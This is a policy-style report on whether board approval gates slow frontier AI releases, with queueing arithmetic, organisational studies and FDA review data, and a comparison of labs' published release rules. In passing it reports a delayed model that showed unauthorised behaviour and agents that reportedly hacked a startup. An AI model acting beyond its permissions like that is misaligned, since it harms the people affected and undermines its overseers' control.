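# Whether board approval gates slow frontier AI model releases

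## The dispute, and how a frontier model reaches release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system close to the limit of what the technology can do at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each lab releases new models every few months, and someone has to approve each release.

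The chief executive usually decides whether to release a frontier model. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and controls it through his shares, wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over model releases. Some labs add a check by the board of directors, the group that supervises a company and can hire and dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors, though at some labs a nonprofit or a trust appoints them. A company can also have both founder control and a board check. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after its stock-market listing in November 2026, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors.

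People disagree about whether requiring board approval slows a lab down. One view, which this report calls the "sign-off view", is that every additional person who must agree adds time, so a founder who decides alone will move faster than a company that has to convene its directors. The other, which it calls the "inputs view", is that chips, data and engineering work determine the release date, and a final signature adds almost no delay.

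### Two views of what sets the pace

The sign-off view depends on leads in this industry being short. Zuckerberg argues that rivals copy innovations within months while customers always want the best model, so that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A month's delay would use up half of that lead. He applies the argument to government policy, saying that anything that slows American releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to American leadership. Extending it to boards relies on a few plausible assumptions about directors. Outside directors have other jobs, and they need papers, time to read them and a date on which they can all meet. They may also be tempted to ask more questions, because a director who approves a harmful model will share the blame but gets no credit for a launch that came two weeks sooner.

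Hashemi, an AI founder and investor, makes a related complaint in *America's AI leadership needs more than one man*. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly committed his company to half of the start-up Reflection AI's $1 billion fundraising target; other investors followed, and the round grew to $2 billion. She argues that when a lead investor hesitates, the others can too, and a small company must meanwhile decide whether it can afford to keep its computing capacity and staff.

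Neither of them discusses a board vote on a model. Applying what they say about government rules and funding rounds to board approval is an inference, and Zuckerberg does not make it. In the same essay he gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them, and he urges other labs to do something similar. He may expect this arrangement to cause little delay. He may also expect to keep control over the final decision, since Heath (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* that Zuckerberg's shares let him effectively determine who sits on the board.

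A better argument for the sign-off view comes from research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents taking over more of the company's research, and predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Sequoia Capital's interview with OpenAI's president, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), is subtitled "Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck". People still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Approval is about as hard to automate as any step in the process, because its purpose is to make a human answerable for the result. If the work before a sign-off shrinks from months to weeks and the sign-off still takes a week, it takes up a larger share of the total time.

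For now, research staff mostly talk about limits other than board approval. OpenAI describes the work as designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding what works to the core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Compute, meaning chips and time on them, is "another gating factor", and projects would have to queue for it with or without a board. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and ranks some 300 internal projects, according to the description of Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).

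Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, gives a similar explanation for bursts of progress in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says a new technique often arrives with an overhang of compute, data and efficiency gains that nobody has yet applied to it. His example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and the technique spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months.

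Zuckerberg has conceded part of this. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Meta's researchers already want to be at the frontier and that "Me setting a deadline for them isn't going to help." If the one person who can order a faster release at Meta cannot get one that way, the power to decide alone matters less than the sign-off view supposes. His remark is less relevant once the model exists and only the release decision remains.

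OpenAI also published figures on how its researchers reallocated compute after a restriction. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined Astra to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. (Those numbers imply that Astra had held roughly a quarter of this compute, and that the total shrank by only about 2%.) The lab as a whole therefore kept working, but that is little help to a lab that cares about the launch date of one particular model. The figures also cover only one week at one company, and the restriction came from security rules, without a board vote.

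### From training run to release

Labs overlap the steps of building a model, but the order is roughly constant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and code. This takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into something like a product. Staff train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training uses the score for each attempt to adjust its later behaviour.

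Testing starts before training ends. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires these tests both during development and before deployment, and sets capability thresholds that trigger further duties. Safety tests check whether the model refuses harmful requests, follows its instructions, and stays within its permissions. Engineers then build safeguards based on the results, such as filters, monitoring, or limits on who gets access. To prepare for launch, the lab reserves chips to serve customers, sets prices, fits the model into its products, and writes a public safety report, usually called a system card. The release may begin with a few customers and widen over days or weeks.

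Approval can come at several points in this process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model may move to the next stage.

Approval before training is the hardest to give on evidence, because the model in question does not exist yet. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while staff ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Labs did not always place a gate so early. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft and which approved the deployment of models above a certain capability threshold. Decisions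 about whether to train a model lay outside its remit. (Despite the name it was a joint body of two companies, and neither company's board of directors.)

Requiring approval before internal deployment can slow a lab's research, because labs now use their newest models to do research. If approval is required only before release, staff can keep using a model that the public never sees. Zuckerberg has called it "quite dangerous" that some labs train more advanced models and do not release them, as quoted in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He is worried about power being concentrated in a few hands, but the practice also matters for speed, because a lab can release a model late without having developed it late.

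Outsiders can also hold up a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval of access. A lab with no board check could receive the same request.

### Gates and oversight power

An approval gate is a point at which work on a model may not proceed until a named person or body agrees. At a management gate, executives or staff who report to the chief executive give that approval. At a board gate, the approval comes from the board of directors or one of its committees, which are smaller groups of directors assigned a subject such as audit, pay or safety. Oversight power is weaker than an approval gate because the overseer has the right to be informed and to delay or reverse a decision, but its consent isn't required beforehand.

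The difference shows when the body does nothing. At a gate, silence stops the model. Under oversight power, silence lets it through.

OpenAI has both a management gate and an overseer. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership makes the decision and is overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI set up the committee with four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI (2025) describes a stronger committee that oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are settled. In practice, its oversight has meant reviewing documents. OpenAI says the committee and the board reviewed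 the safety assessment for the o1 model and would continue to receive regular reports. The researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, describes its role as "overseeing risk management" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). None of these descriptions requires the committee's approval before release, as a board gate would.

### What a gate can cost

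People who say that approval slowed a model down may mean any of three sources of delay. Sign-off wait is the number of days a finished model sits idle only because the approvers have not yet decided. The release bar is the set of tests and safeguards required for approval, which take time even when all goes well. Rework is the extra training, testing or safeguard work needed when a model falls short of the bar.

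Setting a bar for acceptable risk and reworking a model until it meets that bar are part of ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle: a firm sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. None of these steps depends on who gives final approval.

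Recent delays at OpenAI seem to come mostly from its safety standard and the work needed to meet it. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company put off GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Jain did not mention a pending board vote. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, described the August training restrictions in the same way: however long it takes to reach the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The requirements also took engineering time and computing power. Help Net Security reports that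 OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run trained models. OpenAI accepts that its requirements slow releases, which is good evidence that a demanding standard takes time to meet but almost no evidence about the effect of boards.

A lab without an independent board can set the same bar. Its managers can order the same tests and send the same model back for the same repairs. A fair estimate of what a board costs therefore compares a lab with itself, once with a board gate and once with managers alone:

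$$C_{board} = (W_b - W_m) + (B_b - B_m) + (R_b - R_m)$$

Here $W$ is the sign-off wait, $B$ the time spent on meeting the release bar and $R$ the rework, all in days; the subscript $b$ marks the lab with a board gate and $m$ the same lab with only a management gate. If the directors apply the bar that managers would have applied anyway, the last two differences are zero and only the extra wait remains. (The sum also assumes that these delays fall one after another, with no other work going on in the meantime, so it is an upper limit.)

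In a hypothetical example, tests and safeguards take 30 days, rework takes 20, and managers need 2 days to decide. Requiring board approval lengthens the decision to 7 days. The model is then ready after 57 days, 5 of them due to the board. Someone comparing this lab with one that released immediately, without tests or rework, would see a 57-day gap and might attribute all of it to the board.

The two views now differ on something measurable. Supporters of the inputs view have to show that $W_b - W_m$ is small and that directors rarely change the standard for release. Supporters of the sign-off view have to show either that waits are long or that boards demand more than managers would.

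The second way is harder to rule out. Meta's directors are to approve the release criteria themselves, and if they choose stricter ones than Zuckerberg would have chosen, the board is responsible for the extra testing and rework. Criteria fixed early might also save time, if they give engineers a known target and spare them a late surprise. When the criteria are vague, it is harder to separate the time spent meeting them from the time spent waiting for a decision. Ziosi and colleagues see a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk, so approvers often have to judge whether the evidence is enough, and a request for one more test can reflect a real safety demand or slow decision-making. A board can also have an effect without refusing anything, because managers who know that directors will read the file may test for longer before they submit it. Those extra days would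 appear in the company's records as ordinary testing.

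## When an approval step delays work: theory and studies from other industries

The total time spent on extra waiting, testing and rework is the longest that a board gate could delay a release. The actual delay is often shorter, because several teams work in parallel in the weeks before a launch, and those that finish early can take on some extra work without holding up the release.

### The critical path

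Project planners call the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another a project's critical path. A one-day delay on this path postpones the project's end date by a day, while a delay on a shorter chain postpones it only after using up that chain's spare time, called slack.

Suppose a lab has just saved a model's last checkpoint, the trained version it intends to release. Testing and fixes take another 30 days. Starting the same day, a different team spends 35 days on launch engineering, including reserving chips and fitting the model into products. Without a board review, the model comes out on day 35, five days after testing ends. If directors start their review when testing ends and take 4 days, they finish on day 34 and the launch date does not move. If they take 10 days, they finish on day 40 and the release is 5 days late.

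Write $T$ for the days of testing and fixes, $L$ for the days of launch engineering and $V$ for the days between the end of testing and the directors' decision. The sign-off wait $W$ is then

$$W = \max(T + V,\ L) - \max(T,\ L)$$

With the numbers above, $W$ is zero for any review of up to 5 days, and every further day of review adds a day.

The same review can therefore delay a release at one lab but not at another. If launch engineering took only 20 days, testing would be the longer chain and a 4-day review would delay the release by 4 days. This gives some support to the sign-off view, since OpenAI expects agents to take over more of its staff's engineering work. If agents speed up launch engineering first, they remove the slack that now keeps a board review from delaying the release, but if they speed up testing first, the slack grows.

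Other delays can also use up slack. If testing overruns by 3 days, only 2 days of slack remain, and the 4-day review delays the release by 2 days. Some launch tasks may have to wait for the review, such as publishing a safety report that describes safeguards the directors must first accept. Time spent on the review or on those tasks then delays the release.

### Waiting for the committee to meet

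Directors usually decide at a meeting, and the wait for the meeting may be much longer than the discussion. If a committee meets every 30 days and a model is equally likely to finish testing on any day of the cycle, the average wait is 15 days. The average wait is longer when meetings are irregular. If the gaps between meetings alternate between 10 and 50 days, the committee still meets every 30 days on average, but a model is five times as likely to finish during a long gap as during a short one, and the average wait rises to nearly 22 days.

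Slack absorbs the first few days of each wait. The table is based on the 5 days of slack from the example and the assumption that directors decide on the day they meet.

| When the committee meets | Average wait for a meeting | Average delay to the release |
|---|---|---|
| On call, within 2 days | 1 day | none |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 0.3 days |
| Every two weeks | 7 days | 2.9 days |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 10.4 days |
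| Every 90 days | 45 days | 40.1 days |

For this lab, a board gate adds no delay if the committee is on call and ten days if it meets monthly. A lab that knows the meeting dates in advance can wait less than the average for a monthly committee by planning its testing around those dates, but its testers then have a deadline.

Requiring approval from several committees in turn lengthens the delay. In Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription*, an AI governance researcher criticises a consultancy's advice that companies adopting AI should set up at least seven oversight structures. Work has to wait at each one, and if a project needs consent from several bodies that meet monthly or quarterly, waiting for meetings can add months. The post is an opinion piece without data, but simple arithmetic supports this point. If a project must clear four monthly committees with unrelated dates one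 after another, it waits 60 days on average. If all four consider it at once, it waits only for the last of them to meet, which takes 24 days on average. The researcher also warns that when many bodies share a decision, each may assume that another has looked closely, but accepts that a hospital or a bank might want friction, provided someone has chosen it deliberately.

Directors may also send back a model that managers would have approved. If they do this for one release in ten and the repairs take 30 days, the average is 3 days of repairs per release. The delay falls entirely on that one release, which launches about 25 days late because slack in the schedule absorbs the rest. A lab with four flagship releases a year would go two and a half years on average between such delays, so a year or two of smooth launches is weak evidence that a gate causes little delay.

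The repaired model also has to go back to the committee. If the committee meets every 30 days and a repair starts on the day of a meeting, a 30-day repair is ready for the next meeting, but a 31-day repair misses it and the model waits another 29 days.

### Release lag and release interval

An outsider can't always detect a slow approval process by counting releases, because a lab with one may release just as often. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 90 days, on days 0, 90, 180 and 270, and each one waits 20 days for approval. The models come out on days 20, 110, 200 and 290, still 90 days apart. The release lag is 20 days, but the release interval is the same as it would be without a gate. Customers always use a model that is 20 days older than it could be, and a rival gets 20 more days to catch up.

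The interval would change only while the lag was changing. When the lab first introduced the gate, one interval would lengthen to 110 days, and later intervals would return to their previous length. If the lag grew by 5 days with each model, every interval would be 95 days.

A gate slows releases more if it delays the start of the next model. That can happen if the lab needs the finished model for its research but isn't allowed to use it internally before approval, or if the people answering the directors' questions would otherwise be training the next model. In the worst case, the next model starts the full 20 days late. The interval between releases rises to 110 days, and the lab goes from about four releases a year to just over three. The delay grows by 20 days with every model, so after four models the lab is 80 days behind, compared with 20 for the lab whose next project starts on time.

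An observer therefore can't detect a constant lag from release frequency alone. They also need the date each model was technically finished and the date it was released to the public. Drug regulators publish something close to this pair of dates, which is one reason to look at them below.

### Approvers in a row

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) models how often a chain of approvers rejects good projects. The model assumes that every evaluator sometimes rejects good projects and sometimes accepts bad ones. The probability that one evaluator approves a project with net benefit $x$ is $p(x)$, which is higher for better projects.

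They compare two ways of arranging two evaluators. In a hierarchy the evaluators stand in series: the lower bureau forwards what it likes to the higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy they work in parallel, like two firms in a market, and a project that one rejects can still find a home with the other. The chances of acceptance are

$$f_{hierarchy} = p^2 \qquad f_{polyarchy} = p + (1-p)\,p = 2p - p^2$$

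The hierarchy accepts fewer projects of every kind. It lets through less rubbish and also loses more good work.

Their model has two evaluators but extends easily to three. If each of three approvers wrongly rejects 5% of good projects, and their mistakes are independent, the chain approves $0.95^3$, or about 86%, of good projects. If each also wrongly accepts 20% of bad projects, the chain approves only 0.8% of bad projects.

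Whether another approver is worth having depends on how many projects are bad and how much harm they do. Let a share $\alpha$ of projects be good, each worth $z_1$, and let each bad one cost $z_2$. An approver passes good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$. Adding a second approver after the first pays off when

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_2\,p_2(1-p_2) \;>\; \alpha\,z_1\,p_1(1-p_1)$$

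The left side is the harm avoided when the second approver catches bad projects that the first missed. The right side is the value lost when the second approver blocks good projects by mistake. If 95% of projects are good and the error rates are those above, a second approver is worthwhile once the harm from a bad project exceeds about 5.6 times the benefit of a good one. Someone who thinks a bad frontier release could lead to a serious cyberattack will probably put the ratio far above that, while someone who thinks the worst likely outcome is brief embarrassment will not. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same condition for preferring a hierarchy to a polyarchy, and note that a better initial set of projects favours the polyarchy.

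An AI lab normally reworks a rejected model and submits it again, whereas a project rejected in the hierarchy is gone for good. The 14% of good models that a three-stage chain rejects would therefore be delayed. If each unnecessary repair took 30 days, the chain would delay good models by about 4 days on average. Only part of that delay would be due to a board, because most labs already have managers checking releases. Adding directors as a third layer after two layers of management would stop a further 4.5% of good models and add about 1.4 days to the average delay.

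The doubtful assumption in the formula is that directors and managers make mistakes independently. Directors usually read a safety report that managers prepared, so they will tend to share the managers' mistakes. They will then stop fewer good models than the formula predicts and catch fewer bad ones, and if they always agreed with the managers, their review would cause no rework and prevent no harm.

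A committee also differs from a chain because its members vote. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares the arrangements and works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. With the same error rates as before, a three-member committee that decides by majority passes 99.3% of good projects and 10.4% of bad ones, compared with 95% and 20% for a single approver. Requiring all three to agree gives the same 86% and 0.8% as the chain. A lab that wants a board gate but worries about wrongful refusals may want to consider the voting rule.

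### Does one decision-maker move faster?

Sah and Stiglitz focus on how often approvers make mistakes and say little about how long they take to decide. Management scholars long believed, in line with the sign-off view, that one powerful person decides faster than a group, and some advised leaders to decide alone when speed was essential.

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, tested that advice against eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. She studied them in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had recently entered the market and the technology was changing quickly. Her team interviewed each chief executive and everyone who reported directly to them, then combined their accounts into a timeline for one or two major decisions per firm, typically whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. They timed each decision from the first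 deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, until the firm committed itself.

Eisenhardt found that four firms were fast, averaging 2.8 months per decision, and four were slow, averaging 14. (Counting each decision in her table once gives 2.4 and 12 months, which is still about a fivefold difference.) She found no pattern linking speed to how much power the chief executive held, and some autocrats were fast while others were slow. The autocrat at a firm she calls Alpha worked alone on a new product for most of a year, presented it, met opposition from his whole team, and then chose something else without consulting anyone. The decision took 12 months. Her explanation is that executives with the authority to decide can still be delayed by a lack of information, a lack of time or the fear of being wrong.

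The fast teams followed current figures on bookings, cash and engineering schedules weekly or even daily. They considered several options at once, so that they had a fallback if one failed. Their chief executives relied on one or two very experienced advisers. When the new chief executive at one firm found nobody suitable on his team, he hired a 55-year-old consultant who had run companies and sat on several boards.

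All four fast teams also settled disagreements in the same way, which one vice-president called "consensus with qualification". Everyone had a say, and if they disagreed, the chief executive chose, often with the executive most affected. At the slowest firm, which took 18 months over a single product, the team waited for everyone to agree. An executive there complained that this effectively gave each of them a veto. The argument ended only when several opponents left the company.

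A founder's power to decide alone did not make firms faster, and consulting more people did not make them slower, which counts against the simplest form of the sign-off view. But the fast firms' method depends on one person being able to end an argument. A board gate takes that power away from the chief executive, at least for a release, while oversight power leaves it largely intact and so is closer to what the fast firms did.

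Boards also had a small part in the study, but directors were not the bottleneck at Omicron or Alpha. The team at Omicron, one of the slow firms, spent 12 months deciding whether it needed a new strategy. The directors then pressed for an answer, and the chief executive chose the strategy in 6 months by dropping the search for consensus. Alpha's executives agreed that a board meeting had prompted their product decision, which still took a year.

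Eight firms are too few to settle much, and Eisenhardt formed her hypotheses from these cases, so she had no separate sample to test them on. She calls her evidence that fast decisions improved company performance tenuous. The decisions she studied also differ from a release sign-off. The firms spent most of the months before a decision working out what the options were, and that work is largely over by the time a model reaches a lab's directors. Her findings apply better to earlier arguments inside a lab, such as whether a worrying test result calls for more training.

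Centralised power may also slow decisions indirectly, by encouraging office politics. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, also studied eight microcomputer firms and found that autocratic chief executives engaged in politics and provoked it among their subordinates. Eisenhardt notes in the later article that politics seemed to slow decisions.

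### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies offer a closer match to a sign-off, because many require someone outside the team to approve each change before it goes live. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes to computer systems. Companies do this partly because, under many regulations, people may not approve their own work.

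Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim studied these approvals as part of DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme on software teams that Google later acquired. The programme relies on surveys in which people who build and run software describe their own organisations. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists the measures it started with in 2014: how often a team deploys changes, the lead time for a change (roughly, from finished code to live service), the time to recover from a failure, and the share of changes that cause a failure.

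Their 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, says that external approvals were negatively correlated with lead time, deployment frequency and restore time, and not correlated with the failure rate. The negative correlation with lead time means longer lead times, as the book's next sentences make clear. The book concludes that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". DORA's guidance for companies, *Streamlining change approval*, repeats that external approval hurts delivery and that the researchers found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failures.

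This is the best evidence for the sign-off view from any of these industries, because it concerns an actual approval step and finds that the step slowed work without visibly improving safety. A change advisory board also resembles a board of directors in that it knows the work in less detail than the team that did it. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend review by colleagues close to the work and automated checks that catch bad changes.

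The surveys show only correlations, however. Companies with fragile systems or nervous regulators may be more likely to adopt outside approval, and they would probably be slow anyway. The same bias could hide a benefit. If companies with failure-prone systems adopt approvals that then prevent some failures, the two effects could cancel and leave no correlation between approvals and failures.

Software changes also differ from model releases. A software team may deploy many times a week, usually in small steps that it can reverse within minutes. A fixed wait is very long compared with the afternoon it took to write a change, and teams that face one tend to bundle changes together, which makes failures harder to trace. A lab releasing four flagship models a year has months of work behind each and no reason to bundle them. It can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not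 one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded. DORA counts failures such as outages, which show up quickly and which a team can find without a committee if it watches its service closely. Error logs are much less useful for learning whether criminals will find a new use for a released model.

### Drug review before and after 1992

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. This is an approval gate with recorded submission and approval dates. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews. In return, the FDA promised to meet targets, and it now aims to decide on most drugs within 10 months and on priority drugs within 6.

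Reviews got much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the agency approved between 1980 and 2022. The median time from first submission to approval was 26.6 months before the 1992 fee law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, gives a median of 29 months in 1987 and 17 within two years of the fee law. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001. The last two sources cover different sets of drugs, and one reports medians while the other reports averages, but both show a fall of about 40%.

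The FDA still had to approve every drug, but the time it took to do so fell by more than half over the whole period. Money and targets could therefore remove much of the delay that companies had complained about without ending the approval requirement.

It is less clear how much of the fall was in pure waiting time. The time is measured from the first submission, so it also includes any time a company spent answering objections and reapplying, which would count as rework in an AI lab. The standard of evidence also changed. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues point out that the 2012 law opened faster routes to drugs without evidence that they improved on existing treatments. The share of new drugs that used at least one special designation or faster route was 49.0% before 1992, 49.7% between the two laws and 74.4% afterwards. According to the review article, the share of applications that were eventually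 approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. Companies may have submitted better applications, or the FDA may have become easier to satisfy, and the percentages alone are not enough to determine which.

Drug approvals also show that release counts can mislead. The FDA approved an average of 23.1 new drugs a year before 1992, 29.8 between 1992 and 2012, and 45.0 after 2012. Cutting the lag from 26.6 to 9.9 months brings forward only the drugs already in the queue, which at the old rate of about two a month is a one-time gain of some 32 approvals. A lasting rise from 23 a year to 45 requires more drugs to enter the process, and many of the additional ones were cancer treatments and biologics (medicines derived from living cells). Faster review may have encouraged companies to develop more drugs, but that effect is separate from the shorter wait.

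Some reviewers also save time by starting early. Under the FDA's "fast track", a company can submit parts of its application before the whole is complete. A similar scheme for cancer drugs, Real-Time Oncology Review, lets staff see important trial data in advance. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals*, a study of 146 new uses for existing medicines, found that reviews under this scheme took roughly half as long as other priority reviews of cancer drugs. Part of the saving probably comes from how reviews are timed, since official review times exclude work done before the full application arrives. This hardly matters to the company, because the early work overlaps with its own preparation and so doesn't add to the total time.

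### Decisions made just before a deadline

Faster drug reviews may have led to more safety problems. In March 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. They counted a problem when the agency withdrew a drug or gave it a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a label.

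The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, argued that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline anyway, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports. Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed many.

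That is about 13 drugs against 11. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings matter, and the correction cut the ratio to three from nearly five. The two sides also seem to have defined "near-deadline" differently, since Carpenter put only 28% of the drugs in that category while Throckmorton spoke of the vast majority.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) upheld the main claim with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. To reduce the risk that differences between the drugs explained this pattern, they also matched near-deadline approvals with similar ones made at other times. Based on FDA advisory committee records, they suggested that the rush leaves less time for the last stage of the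 process, when staff settle the wording of labels and plans for managing known risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this article also had errors in its data and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already written to the journal about the 2008 study, so each side was defending a position. One possible explanation is that reviewers use all the time available on drugs that worry them, and those drugs would cause more safety problems no matter when the FDA approved them. The pile-up before deadlines is fairly well established, since even the FDA's own official described it. It is still unclear whether the deadlines themselves made the drugs less safe.

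### A gate for a few releases a year

At the FDA and the change advisory boards, many applicants compete for the same reviewers, so extra staff or fewer cases shorten the wait for everyone. A board committee that reviews one flagship model every three months has no such queue. The wait comes mostly from its meeting schedule, and a lab can fix that by telling directors when to expect a model and asking them to be available. With four releases a year, an on-call committee has to hold four extra meetings.

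FDA staff spend ten months examining the trial data themselves, while corporate directors mostly rely on a report by the company's staff. A board that reviewed AI models the way the FDA reviews drugs would fall behind the pace of development. If a lab finished a model every 90 days and each one spent 300 days in review, three or four would be waiting at any time, and the newest model on sale would be several generations old.

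The deadline evidence carries over more directly. A committee with 5 days of slack between the last test and a planned launch is like a reviewer shortly before a target date, except that colleagues have booked the chips and customers may know the day. If directors approve on time because they have no time to do anything else, their punctual record makes the gate appear to cause little delay, even though it catches very little. Starting the review earlier relieves the pressure without moving the launch. In the example, directors who begin reading test results on day 10 have 25 days before launch engineering ends, while those who begin on day 30 have 5. Directors who start early would still have to judge the last results, which often come from the repaired model, in the final few days.

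## Who must approve a release, on paper and in practice

Directors can hold up a release only if someone has to ask them, or if they hear about it in time to object. The table lists the rules five labs have published. None of the labs requires the full board to vote on each new model. Meta comes closest, because its independent directors are to approve the release criteria and check releases against them.

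| Lab | Document and date | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can delay or reverse | Must directors consent first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; attorneys general's conditions, October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC and the full board | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 version (Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026) | Staff who write the risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers | No, but the board and the trust hear first |
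| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Not stated | No board role stated |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025; Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026 | Research and product reviewers | A leadership team | Independent directors review releases | For the criteria, yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Staff who "own" each risk | Not stated | Not stated | No board role stated |

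### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a review of any release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that earlier safeguards don't already address. This includes every frontier model meant for the public, powerful agents that only staff will use, and major changes to old models, such as publishing their weights. Smaller models derived from one that stayed below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no new safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

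Staff run automated tests on a covered model and report the results to the group. Its members can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or they can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write another report, on its safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones.

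Deep dives and extra tests could take weeks, and OpenAI has tried to keep them from delaying releases. Engineers start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has, and they reuse safeguards from earlier launches. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it now releases models more often, and it asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

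OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no power to stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The same person decides whether to release, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group's fast-track process is for urgent risks, not urgent launches.

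### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

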